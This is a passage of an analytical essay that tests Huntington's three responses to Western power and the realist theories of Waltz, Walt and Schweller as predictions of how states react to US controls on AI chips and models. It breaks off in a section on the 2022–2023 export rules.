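# Huntington's isolation, band-wagoning and balancing as predictions of how states respond to a Western-led AI regime

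## What Huntington meant by isolation, band-wagoning and balancing

Samuel Huntington was an American political scientist at Harvard, best known for his claim that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be cultural. Huntington (1993) made that claim in *The Clash of Civilizations?*, published in Foreign Affairs, where he also remarked that non-Western states respond to Western power in three ways. They isolate themselves, try to join the West (band-wagoning), or build up their own strength against it (balancing). He had in mind armies, trade and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The United States has since gained another kind of power over other countries, because its firms design most of the chips on which advanced AI depends and build many of the best models, and its government can forbid their sale abroad. Do other states respond to that power in the same three ways,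 and does Huntington's cultural account predict their choices better than theories based only on power and threat?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run such models. Growth in compute is one driver of recent AI progress, along with better algorithms and data, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by the legal blog Inside Privacy in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A government that controls the supply of chips therefore has some influence over who can build a frontier model. It exercises that influence through export controls, which require a licence before an item, or access to it, goes to a foreign country or person.

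Control over a model weakens when its developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because anyone with enough compute can then download, run and modify the model. The same experts found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

### The paragraph of 1993

Huntington defined a civilisation as the broadest cultural group with which a person strongly identifies, short of the human species. Civilisations differ in language, history, religion, customs and institutions, and in how people identify themselves. He counted seven or eight major ones: Western, Confucian, Japanese, Islamic, Hindu, Slavic-Orthodox, Latin American and "possibly African". He expected states to remain the most powerful actors in world politics, but with their worst conflicts occurring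 along the borders between civilisations and their alliances forming within them.

Huntington described the three responses in a part of his article about Western dominance. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, no military could match the West's, and Western governments largely controlled the decisions of the United Nations Security Council and the International Monetary Fund. Non-Westerners complained that the West used these bodies to serve itself while claiming to speak for the world community, and Huntington thought there was a good deal of truth in this. He then separated two sources of conflict, differences in power and in culture. Each of the three responses involves a position on both, which causes problems later.

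Huntington took the phrase "the West and the Rest" from Kishore Mahbubani, a Singaporean diplomat who had used it as the title of a 1992 essay in The National Interest. Huntington expected world politics to centre on the conflict between the two and on how other civilisations responded to Western power and values. He wrote that these responses generally take "one or a combination of three forms".

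Isolation, the extreme case, means that a state insulates its society from Western penetration or "corruption" (Huntington's quotation marks) and opts out of a global community that the West dominates. Huntington's examples were Burma and North Korea. He thought this course had serious disadvantages and said few states had pursued it exclusively. Even North Korea did not, since a few pages later he describes it selling missiles to Syria and Iran, and such cooperation with other non-Western states counts as balancing.

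Huntington used "band-wagoning" to mean trying to join the West and accept its values and institutions. He presented this as the equivalent of a term in international relations theory, which is a little misleading, since realists use the word for siding with a stronger or more threatening power, whatever one's values. By Huntington's definition, a government that signs a defence pact with Washington but changes nothing at home has not band-wagoned, because it isn't trying to become Western.

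A balancing state develops its own economic and military power and cooperates with other non-Western societies against the West, while keeping its indigenous values and institutions. Huntington summarised this as "to modernize but not to Westernize". The summary is poor because it leaves out opposition to the West, and a state can modernise without Westernising and have no quarrel with the West.

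### Who is able to join

A government that wants to join the West may find that it can't. Huntington used the name "torn country" for a state with a fairly uniform culture whose people disagree about which civilisation they belong to. Typically the leaders want to band-wagon while the country's history and traditions are non-Western. To change its civilisation, such a country must meet three requirements:

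- its political and economic elite must support the move with some enthusiasm;
- its public must at least acquiesce;
- the dominant groups in the civilisation it wants to enter must be willing to take it in.

In 1993 he judged that Mexico largely met all of these and that Turkey met the first two. He doubted that Russia met any of them. Turkey was his model case. It had been in NATO for decades, had backed the West in the Gulf War and had applied to join the European Community. He predicted flatly that it would not get in, and quoted President Turgut Özal's explanation that "we are Muslim and they are Christian". More than thirty years later, Turkey is still not a member. It is less clear that religion is the reason, since European officials also pointed to Turkey's poverty and human rights record.

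Huntington took a harder view of such attempts when he expanded the article into a book, *The Clash of Civilizations and the Remaking of World Order* (1996), writing that efforts to redefine a country's civilisation had so far failed everywhere. He now saw Europe's continued refusal to admit Turkey as eroding support for the change among Turks, while an Islamic revival grew and the Westernising elite lost influence.

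The requirement that the West be willing has the clearest parallel in AI policy. A state cannot band-wagon unless the West accepts it, just as it cannot buy a controlled chip unless US officials approve the licence. The parallel is loose because approving a shipment of chips commits the seller to much less than admitting Turkey to the European Community, which would have meant open borders and shared laws. A government may therefore approve a shipment to a buyer it would never accept as Western.

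The 1993 article also ranks countries by how hard it is for them to join the West, and this ranking may be more useful for prediction than the three responses themselves. Huntington held that the obstacles are smallest for Latin American and East European countries, greater for the Orthodox countries of the former Soviet Union, and greater still for Muslim, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist societies. He treated Japan as a special case, an associate member of the West. Countries that do not wish to join, or cannot, "for reason of culture and power", compete with the West instead by developing at home and cooperating with one another. The ranking therefore supplies a rule for predicting which states will respond in which way, which the famous paragraph lacks: the further a state's culture is from the West's, the more likely the state is to balance.

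### The Confucian-Islamic connection

Huntington was thinking mainly of cooperation in the arms trade. He reported that China had helped Algeria build a research reactor, sold nuclear technology to Iran and apparently shipped missile components to Pakistan. He called this the Confucian-Islamic connection, and his account of it is the part of the article that most resembles the present dispute over chips.

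During the Cold War, arms control aimed at a stable balance between two armed blocs. Huntington argued that its aim afterwards was to stop non-Western societies from developing weapons that could threaten Western interests. To this end the West negotiated treaties, used its economic weight, and restricted sales of weapons and of the technology for making them. It presented non-proliferation as a universal norm, threatened those who broke it and offered some benefits to those who complied. Non-Western states claimed a right to whatever weapons they thought their security required. Huntington quoted an Indian defence minister's lesson from the Gulf War: "Don't fight the United States unless you have nuclear weapons."

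Huntington called this contest a race of "buildup versus hold-down", in which one side builds weapons and the other tries to prevent it. In an ordinary arms race, both sides build, and the winner depends on resources and skill. He thought the hold-down side could slow its opponents but not stop them. His reasons were that non-Western economies were growing, that firms and governments in the West and elsewhere could make money by selling technology and expertise, and that the leading states of each region had political motives to arm. Elsewhere in the book, he made the same argument about advanced technology in general. He expected the West to try to limit its spread to keep its lead, but thought this was becoming harder in a connected world, especially without a single agreed enemy. Even in the Cold War, when there was such an enemy, he credited technology controls with only "some modest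 effectiveness".

Huntington's forecast has a mixed record on the weapons he was discussing. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, but Libya, Iraq and Algeria, which he listed in 1993 as apparently seeking the bomb, never built one. The hold-down failed in one of these cases and succeeded in three, so it was not "bound to fail", as he put it, though the successes were partly due to war and sanctions rather than the controls he had in mind.

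Huntington's case also differs from AI in two ways. First, the West he described was cutting its own forces while it restrained others. The United States is building AI as fast as it can while restraining others, so a rival that keeps growing may still fall further behind. Second, non-proliferation rested on a treaty that most states had signed and that they agreed in 1995 to extend indefinitely. No comparable treaty supports American chip licences, so a government can object to them as the policy of one country and its partners without rejecting any norm it has accepted.

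In 1993 Huntington said that the connection might or might not last. In the book he thought a general anti-Western coalition unlikely in the near future, because Islamic and Chinese societies probably had less in common with each other than each had with the West. He noted that Chinese enthusiasm was muted and that President Jiang Zemin had declared in 1995 that China would form an alliance with nobody. He now called Russia, Japan and India "swing" civilisations, which would side sometimes with the West and sometimes with its challengers.

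India's place in that group is hard to reconcile with the earlier ranking. Huntington put Hindu societies among those that should find joining the West hardest, yet he expected India and the United States to draw closer over time because they shared an interest in containing China. That reason is about power and doesn't depend on his ideas about civilisations.

### The responses in the 1996 book

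The book also returns to the three responses, under new names and with a different question in view. Huntington now asked how the leaders of non-Western societies had reacted to two things, modernisation and Westernisation. By modernisation he meant industry, cities, literacy, wealth and the like; by Westernisation, the adoption of Western culture. Some leaders reject both, some embrace both, and some embrace the first and reject the second. (He also renamed the Confucian civilisation "Sinic", on the ground that Chinese civilisation is more than Confucianism and extends beyond China.)

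Rejectionism corresponds to isolation. Japan largely followed this course from its first contact with Europeans in 1542 until the middle of the nineteenth century. It acquired firearms but restricted Christianity, and in the seventeenth century it expelled all Westerners. An American naval squadron forced the country open in 1854. China's seclusion also ended by force, with the Opium War. In 1993 Huntington wrote that isolation had serious drawbacks and was rare. By 1996 he thought improvements in transport and communication had made it "simply not a viable option", except perhaps for small rural communities content to live at subsistence.

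Kemalism corresponds to band-wagoning. Its premise is that a country has to become Western to become modern. It is named after Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who in the 1920s and 1930s replaced Turkey's religious courts with a legal code based on Switzerland's, switched Turkish to Roman script and banned the fez.

Reformism holds that a society can modernise while keeping its own culture. Late imperial China's slogan for this was "Chinese learning for the fundamental principles, Western learning for practical use", and Japan had a similar one about Japanese spirit and Western technique. Huntington considered reformism the most popular response among non-Western elites, and thought that societies tend to move towards it over time. They borrow a good deal of Western culture early in modernisation, but as they grow richer and stronger, they regain confidence in their own culture and borrow less. If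 he is right, a state's response depends partly on how far it has modernised, and a state that borrows eagerly from the West now may later become its rival.

Reformism differs from balancing in that it need not be directed against the West. The phrase "to modernize but not to Westernize" makes the two easy to confuse. *A Small World?*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of another article Huntington published late in 1996, gives his list of societies that had become modern without becoming Western: Japan, Singapore, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and, to a lesser degree, Iran. Of these, only Iran was working against the United States. Japan was a treaty ally, and Taiwan and Saudi Arabia relied on American arms.

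Such states haven't isolated themselves, and they aren't balancing. They haven't band-wagoned in Huntington's sense either, since by his own account they kept their culture. His 1993 scheme therefore has no category for a government that accepts Western technology and protection, keeps its own values and doesn't want to oppose anybody. That is a serious omission for a scheme that is supposed to cover purchases of American chips, because such buyers are easy to imagine and may turn out to be common.

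Some of Huntington's first critics questioned whether countries could modernise without becoming Western. *The Clash at 20*, a 2013 anniversary collection from Foreign Affairs, reprints several of them. Gerard Piel, a former head of Scientific American, thought that developing countries all aspire to the Western model and take on Western ideas as they industrialise. If he is right, balancing cannot last, because the countries doing it will slowly become Western. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, agreed with Huntington that the great question for these societies was whether they could be modern without being Western. Huntington believed that Japan had managed it, to which she replied only "Maybe." The book's answer, that wealth strengthens local cultures, is more convincing than Piel's view for Saudi Arabia or China. It is less obviously right for Taiwan,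 which held its first direct presidential election in the year the book came out.

When the book turns to the rise of China, Huntington uses "balancing" and "bandwagoning" again, but in the realists' sense, to describe the choices of China's neighbours. A quotation from him on band-wagoning is therefore unclear unless the writer says which sense he meant.

### Whether the paragraph can predict

Huntington called the claims in his article "descriptive hypotheses as to what the future may be like", and he said in the preface to the book that it is not a work of social science. But in the first chapter he wrote that a "crucial test" of a paradigm, by which he meant a simplified picture of the world, is whether its predictions turn out more accurate than those of its rivals. He gave Russia and Ukraine as an example. John Mearsheimer, a realist, had written that the two countries were ripe for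 a security competition. Huntington replied that their shared culture made war between them less likely, and that Ukraine might instead split between its Orthodox east and its more Western-looking west. Parts of the east did break away in 2014, with Russian backing, but Russia also seized Crimea that year and invaded the whole country in 2022, so Mearsheimer was closer to right about war.

In his reply to critics, which Foreign Affairs also reprints, Huntington admitted that his paradigm would not have predicted Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. He argued that anomalies never refute a paradigm, and that only a rival that explains more in equally simple terms can do so. This is fair up to a point, since no theory of world politics gets everything right. But it means that counting his correct and incorrect predictions about AI settles little until someone compares the result with a rival theory's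 record.

Huntington's phrase "one or a combination" allows seven possible patterns: each of the three responses alone, any two together, or all three. A state that responds to the West at all is likely to fit one of them, so the paragraph on its own rules out almost nothing. Using it as a forecast requires assumptions that Huntington did not state.

Using Huntington's three responses as predictions assumes that each state has a main response, and that an observer can identify it by criteria fixed before looking at the cases. For AI, the criteria might be as follows. A state isolates itself if it chooses to keep out foreign chips, models and networks. A country that wants the chips but cannot get a licence does not count, because Huntington was describing states that opt out. A state band-wagons if it adopts Western rules and institutions along with the technology. It balances if it builds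 its own chips and models and pools its efforts with other non-Western states to reduce American power over it. Buying American hardware does not by itself show which response a state has chosen.

A forecaster must also assume that Huntington's ranking of obstacles can be used to predict how each state will respond. On that assumption, the ranking gives testable predictions. Brazil should find it easiest to join an American-led AI order, and Russia should find it harder. China, India, the United Arab Emirates and the Muslim and Buddhist states of Southeast Asia should find it hardest, and should lean towards balancing. Kazakhstan is hard to place because Huntington listed it among Muslim countries, but it is also a former Soviet republic, and the book notes its large Russian minority.

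Applying these categories to AI also assumes that American control of AI is a form of Western power, so that a state's response to one is a response to the other. In 1993 it was reasonable to treat Washington, London and Paris as a directorate, but Washington alone issues American export licences. European governments may resent depending on it, and if so, the line between the West and the Rest is in the wrong place.

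Applying Huntington's three responses to AI depends mostly on the assumption that governments treat the choice of an AI supplier as a question of identity. Albert Weeks, another of the critics in the Foreign Affairs collection, argued against Huntington that the daily political judgement of particular states, not their civilisation, decides events. He thought states defect from their civilisations all the time, as the Arab governments that fought Iraq in 1991 did. If Weeks is right, a ministry ordering chips will consider price, supply and security, and culture will hardly matter.

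## What realist theories of alliance predict instead

Realists would largely agree with Weeks. Realism is the school of international relations that starts from the premise that no government above states protects them from one another. Each state must therefore look after its own security, and governments with very different cultures tend to behave alike when they are in similar positions. Realists disagree, however, about what frightens governments, and their answer determines whether they expect a given state to side with Washington on AI or against it.

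### Balancing against power

The simplest answer comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which argues that states balance against power. A very strong state may be friendly today but could still use its strength later, so others try to offset it. They can build up their own capabilities or form alliances, which the think tank Defense Priorities calls internal and external balancing. Waltz used "band-wagoning" to mean joining the stronger coalition, and he thought it rare. *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (Walt 1988) quotes his reasoning that secondary states "flock to the weaker side" if they are free to choose, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. Waltz added that the weaker coalition must be able to become strong enough to deter an attack.

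Applied to AI, this implies that because the United States leads, other states should sooner or later work against it, including Germany and Japan as well as China.

Waltz's theory is not much use for forecasting what one government will do, though. Christensen and Snyder point out in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* that it concerns the international system, and explains why wars and balances of power keep recurring. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, finds two claims in Waltz's book, that balances form whatever individual states intend and that competition pushes states into similar behaviour. The difference matters here because a balance in AI could return without most states balancing, if China restored it alone while everyone else bought American chips. In *America Unrivaled*, edited by Ikenberry (2002), Waltz maintained that "balances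 disturbed will one day be restored", but conceded that the theory cannot predict when. Because the theory specifies neither when a balance will return nor which states will restore it, its forecast is hard to prove wrong.

### Balancing against threat

Stephen Walt, who studied under Waltz at Berkeley, noticed that the Cold War did not fit his teacher's theory. Walt's 1988 article puts the American share of gross world product in 1950 at about 40 per cent and the Soviet share at 13.5 per cent, yet most rich countries sided with the Americans. If power alone worried states, he told an interviewer in Fletcher Security Review's *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), they should have ganged up on the United States.

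His solution, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), was balance-of-threat theory, which holds that states balance against whichever state most threatens them, even if it is not the strongest. He accordingly redefined band-wagoning as aligning with the source of danger. An agreement with Washington therefore doesn't show whether a government is balancing or band-wagoning, because the text might be the same either way. A government that signs because it fears China is balancing against China, while one that signs because it fears what Washington will do otherwise is band-wagoning with the United States.

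Walt named four sources of threat:

- **Aggregate power** is a state's total resources, such as population, industry and wealth. AI counts here to the extent that it makes a country richer or technically stronger.
- **Proximity** matters because nearby states can usually do more harm than distant ones.
- **Offensive capability** means forces suited to attack and conquest, as opposed to forces that are useful mainly for defence.
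- **Perceived intentions** are what other governments believe a state wants. A state that seems bent on taking territory, or on deciding who governs elsewhere, alarms them most.

Some of this carries over badly to chips. Distance protects a state less from export controls than from an army, because the refusal of an export licence takes effect anywhere. The power to cut off a customer's cloud services also fits only loosely under "offensive capability", since a government that loses those services still has its territory. It seems safer to use the four sources as Walt did, to work out which great power a state has most reason to fear, and then to treat the state's AI policy as one expected result.

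Walt thought states normally balance, but he allowed for exceptions. In Slantchev's (2001) summary of *The Origins of Alliances*, a state is more likely to band-wagon when it is too weak to add anything to a defensive coalition but can still suffer the threatening power's anger, when it can find no allies, or when the outcome of a war already looks certain. Such a state hopes that the threatening power will moderate its aims. In AI, a state's chance of finding allies depends partly on whether China has good chips to spare. If it does not, a small country that fears Washington has nobody to balance with and so, under Walt's theory, has a reason to give in.

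### The Middle East, 1955 to 1979

Walt tested these ideas mainly on alliances in the Middle East. In 1955 Iraq joined the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed treaty network, and bid for leadership of the region. Syria and Saudi Arabia feared the pact and allied with Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser. Nasser's success then made Egypt look more dangerous to its neighbours than Iraq, and by 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan had left Egypt and were allying with Iraq, with American encouragement. Egypt's bid for dominance ended after Israel defeated it in 1967 and Nasser died in 1970. Its former Arab rivals then found it easier to work with, and they joined or supported the war against Israel in 1973.

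According to Slantchev, Walt found that external threats were the most frequent cause of alliances and that balancing was far more common than band-wagoning. He also found that regional states cared little about the balance between the superpowers and sought superpower help against their neighbours. If that still holds, a government may side with Washington on AI without having any view about American dominance.

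Walt's findings on culture count against Huntington's theory. Ideology had only a modest effect on alliances, and Arab governments readily set it aside for other interests. By 1967 the Soviet Union was backing Egypt, Syria, Iraq and Yemen, while the United States backed Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Lebanon along with Israel, so a shared language and religion did not keep the Arab states on one side. But Walt also found that states with similar political systems were most inclined to ally when they felt fairly secure. A state that faces no serious threat might therefore choose its AI partners on cultural grounds, and Huntington's theory could be right about such states even if it is wrong about threatened ones.

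Walt also found that aid does little on its own to win allies. Recipients usually cared more about the issue than the donor did, bargained harder, and could turn to the other superpower. Aid also made them stronger and so less in need of the donor's advice. Walt expected aid to give a supplier leverage when it had a monopoly on something important, but neither superpower had one in the Middle East because both sold arms. American firms are closer to a monopoly in advanced chips, which is a reason to expect more influence from chips than Walt found from arms, at least until other suppliers catch up.

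In the 1988 article Walt extended the test to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. Iran's behaviour in 1946 shows how easy such cases are to misread. Soviet troops had occupied the north of the country, and breakaway governments held Azerbaijan and the Kurdish region. In August the prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, invited three members of the pro-Soviet Tudeh party into his cabinet. In October he dismissed them, and soon afterwards he prepared to retake Azerbaijan, though Washington had promised him little. An observer in August would have recorded band-wagoning, but Walt thinks the concession was probably tactical. Anyone who classifies a country's AI policy from a single contract risks a similar misreading.

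### Four sources and no weights

Walt thought that all four sources of threat were likely to matter, but that nobody could tell in advance which would matter most in a given case. In a note to the 1988 article, he granted that the balance of threats would be difficult to measure, but added that the balance of power is too. Threats are harder to measure, though, because perceived intentions are in the minds of officials, and the most visible evidence of what officials think is often the alignment that the theory should explain. If an analyst infers from a chip deal that a government trusts Washington, and then cites this trust as the cause of the deal, the explanation is circular.

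Glenn Snyder's *Alliances, Balance, and Stability* (1991) raises a related objection to Walt's term "imbalance of threat". The term implies that threats balance when both sides are equally dangerous, but Snyder found it odd to call a defender dangerous. He also objected that the term conflates what each side can do with what it is resolved to do.

A made-up example shows how much the missing weights matter. Tarvia, a mid-sized state, must choose between two great powers. Power A is far away and makes the best AI chips. Power B is a neighbour with which Tarvia has an old border dispute. In the illustrative scores below, 10 is the most threatening, and the totals weight each source equally.

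| Source of threat (illustrative scores, 0 to 10) | Power A at first | Power A later | Power B throughout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aggregate power | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Proximity | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Offensive capability | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Perceived intentions | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | 26 |

At first B is the greater threat, by 26 to 20, so Tarvia should side with A, and it will probably buy A's chips as part of the bargain. Then A's president demands a piece of Tarvian territory and threatens to withhold chips until he gets it. A's wealth, location and forces are what they were. But Tarvian officials now think much worse of its intentions, the total rises to 27, and the theory predicts that Tarvia will side with B. (This assumes that Tarvia is strong enough to be useful to B and that B will have it. If not, Tarvia may give in to A.)

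The reversal disappears if proximity counts double. B then scores 35 and A only 29, and A could not overtake B even with the worst possible score for intentions. If intentions count double instead, the reversal comes sooner, since a score of 7 for A's intentions would be enough. There is also no agreed rule for combining the scores. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) describes the level of threat as the "product" of the four sources. Schweller probably did not mean multiplication, but multiplying the scores gives 1,134 for A after its demand and 1,575 for B, so Tarvia stays with A.

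So the theory often cannot predict which of two powers a state will choose, but it does predict that a state will become less willing to side with a great power as that power comes to seem more hostile, unless the state is too weak to refuse. The best evidence for or against Walt's theory will therefore come from comparing a single state's AI policy before and after a threat.

### Why so few states balanced after 1991

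The Soviet collapse left the United States without a rival, and on Waltz's theory a coalition should have formed against it. Walt found some signs of one in his chapter of Ikenberry's collection. French and German leaders complained about American unilateralism, and Russia and China signed a treaty of friendship in July 2001. But he called such efforts "half-hearted and ineffective". The most active enemies of the United States at the time were Cuba, Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and North Korea, whose combined economies were about 2 per cent the size of the American economy.

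Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, gives four reasons why America's Cold War allies stayed: existing institutions such as NATO had inertia, the allies wanted insurance against an uncertain future, American protection was a good deal, and Washington directed its worst impulses at other people. It wanted none of its allies' territory and mostly treated their governments with restraint. Russia, China, North Korea and Iran did more to balance American power, he says, because they had more reason to fear it. Huntington would have named much the same opponents, but for cultural reasons. The behavior of these four countries will therefore do little to show which theory is better, so other cases are needed to test them.

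Ikenberry instead attributed the missing coalition to the institutions that bind the United States to its partners and limit its ability to threaten or abandon them. According to Walt, William Wohlforth held that the United States was so far ahead that no state dared to attract its "focused enmity" and its allies preferred to rely on its protection. Fiammenghi describes a curve in which a state gaining power first attracts allies, then provokes opposition, and finally becomes so strong that others can only band-wagon with it. A growing American lead in AI should provoke more balancing if Waltz is right, but end it if Wohlforth is right.

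Robert Pape and T. V. Paul, in separate articles of 2005, argued that states had been opposing the United States gently, which they called soft balancing. Pape meant the use of diplomacy, international institutions and economic measures to delay American policies or make them harder to carry out, without directly challenging American military power. Paul stressed informal cooperation that falls short of an alliance but could grow into one. The standard example is the refusal of France, Germany and Russia at the United Nations in 2003 to support the invasion of Iraq. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *World Out of Balance* (2008), are sceptical, arguing that governments oppose American policies for many reasons besides a wish to restrain American power. This seems right, and the difficulty will be acute in AI diplomacy, where a government may vote for a resolution the United States opposes simply because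 it agrees with the resolution.

Walt argues in a January 2026 article that even close US allies have begun to balance against Washington. Since returning to office, Donald Trump had announced designs on Canada, Greenland and Panama, used tariffs to extract concessions, and threatened force against Denmark. Several leaders, including Keir Starmer of Britain and Lee Jae-myung of South Korea, first tried flattery and small concessions. Walt thinks they were slow to resist because breaking with Washington is damaging and a coalition is hard to organise. But by the time he wrote, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had been to Beijing to outline a "new strategic partnership". Carney had also told an audience at Davos that the countries between the great powers could compete for favour or "combine to create a third path with impact".

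This resembles Tarvia's predicament, since American intentions had changed far more than American power. Walt's evidence for balancing is thin. It consists largely of a visit and a speech, and a country that reduces its dependence on an unreliable partner has not yet joined anyone against it. The article still matters for the comparison with Huntington because Canada and Denmark are Western by any definition. Balance-of-threat theory can account for Western states that resist Washington, but they have no place in a scheme about how the rest of the world responds to the West. If such states start to look for AI suppliers outside the United States because they fear it, that will count in Walt's favour.

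### States that align for gain

The most damaging criticism of Walt came from another realist, Schweller, who observed that Walt had only looked at states under a significant external threat. Such states can resist or submit, and unsurprisingly most resist. Walt's sample leaves out states that join the stronger side because they want something. Schweller held that states balance to keep what they have and band-wagon to get more, so a state may band-wagon without being threatened. Italy declared war on France in 1940 mainly because Mussolini expected a share of the spoils, rather than out of fear of Germany. Stalin entered the war against Japan in 1945 for a similar reason. In Schweller's view, Walt and Waltz both write as if every state were satisfied with its position, when many would take risks to improve it.

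Schweller is right about the sample, and for AI the omission is serious. The obvious reason to side with the United States is to get chips, and a government may want those whether or not it feels threatened. But his explanation can be made to fit almost any agreement, since governments seldom sign what they expect to lose by. To rule anything out, it has to imply that the state would change sides for a better offer. Schweller mentions an old name for such a state, a "kingmaker" between two rivals, which sells its services to the highest bidder. One can check whether a government's alignment follows the better offer.

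Another critic, Steven David, argued that the leaders of fragile regimes balance against whatever most endangers their own rule, including domestic enemies, and will accept help from a hostile foreign power to do it. He called this omnibalancing. Schweller thought Walt's theory could explain most such cases, because a state with a shaky government is weak, and Walt expects weak states to band-wagon more often. That reply works less well for AI, because a ruler who worries about protests may prefer whichever supplier offers the best surveillance tools, even if his generals fear that supplier's government.

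The historian Paul Schroeder rejected the premise that balancing is normal. Writing in 1994 about European politics since the seventeenth century, he found that threatened states had often responded in other ways. Some hid, by declaring neutrality or keeping quiet until the danger passed. Some tried to "transcend" the conflict, meaning to settle it through a wider agreement. Many band-wagoned, and states often balanced only when these other courses had failed. Two of his critics replied that evidence against balancing might support a different branch of realism, in which one dominant state keeps order. Fiammenghi objects that if balancing confirms one kind of realism and its absence confirms another, nothing could count against realism. This section therefore uses Walt's predictions specifically.

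Statistical work has also challenged Walt's balance-of-threat theory. Reiter compared it with a theory of learning, using the alliance choices of small powers in the twentieth century, and found that a small power's experience in the previous world war explained its later choices very well. Schweller later wrote a book about states that fail to balance when they should. According to Herrington's (2012) review, he thought that even a cursory look at history turns up many important cases.

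From the 1950s, the Arab governments Walt studied could nearly always find a superpower willing to arm them against a threat, which made balancing much easier than it had been in Schroeder's Europe. A government that wants AI today can likewise approach either Washington or Beijing. How far Walt's findings apply to AI will depend on how much each is willing and able to supply.

### Hedging

Scholars of Southeast Asia found that the governments they studied neither balanced nor band-wagoned. Evelyn Goh described in 2005 how these governments drew China into trade and regional institutions while encouraging the United States to keep its forces nearby. She called this hedging, in which a state takes a middle position to avoid choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other. Cheng-Chwee Kuik (2008) examined Malaysia and Singapore and found two sets of policies that deliberately offset each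 other. One set aimed to profit from good relations with China, and the other prepared in case those relations went bad. He thought the mixture depended on what the ruling elite needed to justify its rule at home, such as economic growth or a reputation for defending sovereignty.

Walt came close to accepting this. Snyder quotes his later advice that states should align with one side "while maintaining cordial relations with the other". That is sensible, but it makes the categories harder to tell apart. Nearly every American ally trades with China, so if trade were enough, nearly all of them would be hedging. A stricter test is whether the state keeps both rivals as suppliers or partners in the same field. A country meets this test on AI if it pays to maintain a Chinese system alongside an American one so that it can switch in a crisis. The extra spending is good evidence of hedging because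 it buys that option. A country whose citizens use Chinese phones while its data centres run on American chips does not meet the test, because phones and data centres are different fields.

### Predictions, and signs to look for

For these countries, Walt's theory often predicts something different from Huntington's ranking of cultures. India should lean towards Washington because it has a disputed border with China and none with the United States. The United Arab Emirates, which has Iran across the Gulf, and the Southeast Asian states that have maritime disputes with Beijing should lean the same way. Walt (2026) now treats Chinese dominance as a real possibility in *Chinese Hegemony Might Be Happening*, so their reasons for doing so may be growing. Huntington's ranking puts all these countries among those that should find it hardest to join the West.

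Brazil, by contrast, is culturally close to the West, but China is far away and the United States is the only great power in its hemisphere, so on Walt's account it should be warier of Washington than India is. Kazakhstan lies between Russia and China, and the United States is too remote to defend it, so openly balancing against either neighbour would be dangerous. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea should balance against the United States. Schweller's theory yields no such list, because in his view a state that wants to improve its position should side with whoever offers it most.

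The table lists the evidence that would place a state's AI policy under each heading. The timing and terms of a decision matter more than the purchase itself. If a state shows signs of more than one response, the main one is the one for which it spends the most money and gives up the most freedom of action. Whether the pattern lasts also matters, given Qavam's example. Balancing has two rows because, from Washington, a state that balances against China with American help looks very much like a band-wagoner.

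| Response | Signs in AI policy | Cause Huntington expects | Cause Walt expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The state keeps out foreign chips, models and networks that it could obtain. | Fear that Western influence will corrupt the society. | None in particular. A threatened state should look for allies. |
| Band-wagoning (Huntington's sense) | The state adopts Western AI laws, standards and institutions as its own, and keeps them even where they bring no chips. | An elite that wants to be Western, a public that goes along and a West that accepts the country. Cultural closeness makes all this easier. | Little. Shared values matter mainly when a state already feels secure. |
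| Band-wagoning (realist sense) | The state accepts American terms on chips, drops rival suppliers and tolerates American conduct it would otherwise oppose, but leaves its own values and institutions alone. Concessions after a threat suggest fear; concessions after an offer suggest gain. | None in 1993, when his scheme had no category for it. | Fear of the United States in a weak state without useful allies. Schweller would add the hope of gain, with no threat needed. |
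| Balancing against the United States | The state pays for its own chips and models in order to replace American ones, or pools chips, money or rule-making with others to reduce American power. In the soft form, it uses diplomacy and international bodies to obstruct American controls, with evidence that this is the aim. | A culture far from the West's, together with growing strength. | A belief that the United States is the greatest threat, plus the means or the allies to resist it. |
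| Balancing against another power with American help | The state shuts out that power's AI suppliers after a clash or threat, and ties its AI agreements with Washington to defence cooperation. | A shared interest in containing China, as with India. | A neighbour that looks more dangerous than the United States. |
| Hedging | The state keeps American and Chinese suppliers or partners in the same part of its AI system, pays extra to do so and avoids exclusive commitments. | Membership of one of his "swing" civilisations (Russia, Japan and India). | No clear difference in threat between the two powers, or a threat mild enough to allow cordial relations with both. |

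## What the United States restricts and what it offers

What the United States restricts and offers in AI has changed several times since 2022. American officials first restricted chips, mainly for China. They then drew up a plan to ration chips for most of the world, dropped it, and founded a coalition of countries in the AI supply chain. In June 2026 they barred all foreigners from two of the most capable models then available, then lifted the ban eighteen days later. A state's response is hard to interpret without knowing which of these policies it was responding to.

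### Chips for China

The first broad American controls on AI hardware date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, describes them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) as covering advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. Exporters needed a licence to ship these goods to China, and the bureau normally refused to grant one. The controls also apply to chips made abroad with American technology. Without that provision they would have missed most of the chips they were meant to restrict, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but a Taiwanese company manufactures them.

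The first version of the limit depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia soon got around it by slowing those links and sold the modified chips in China. In October 2023 the bureau switched to a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, has a TPP of about 15,800.

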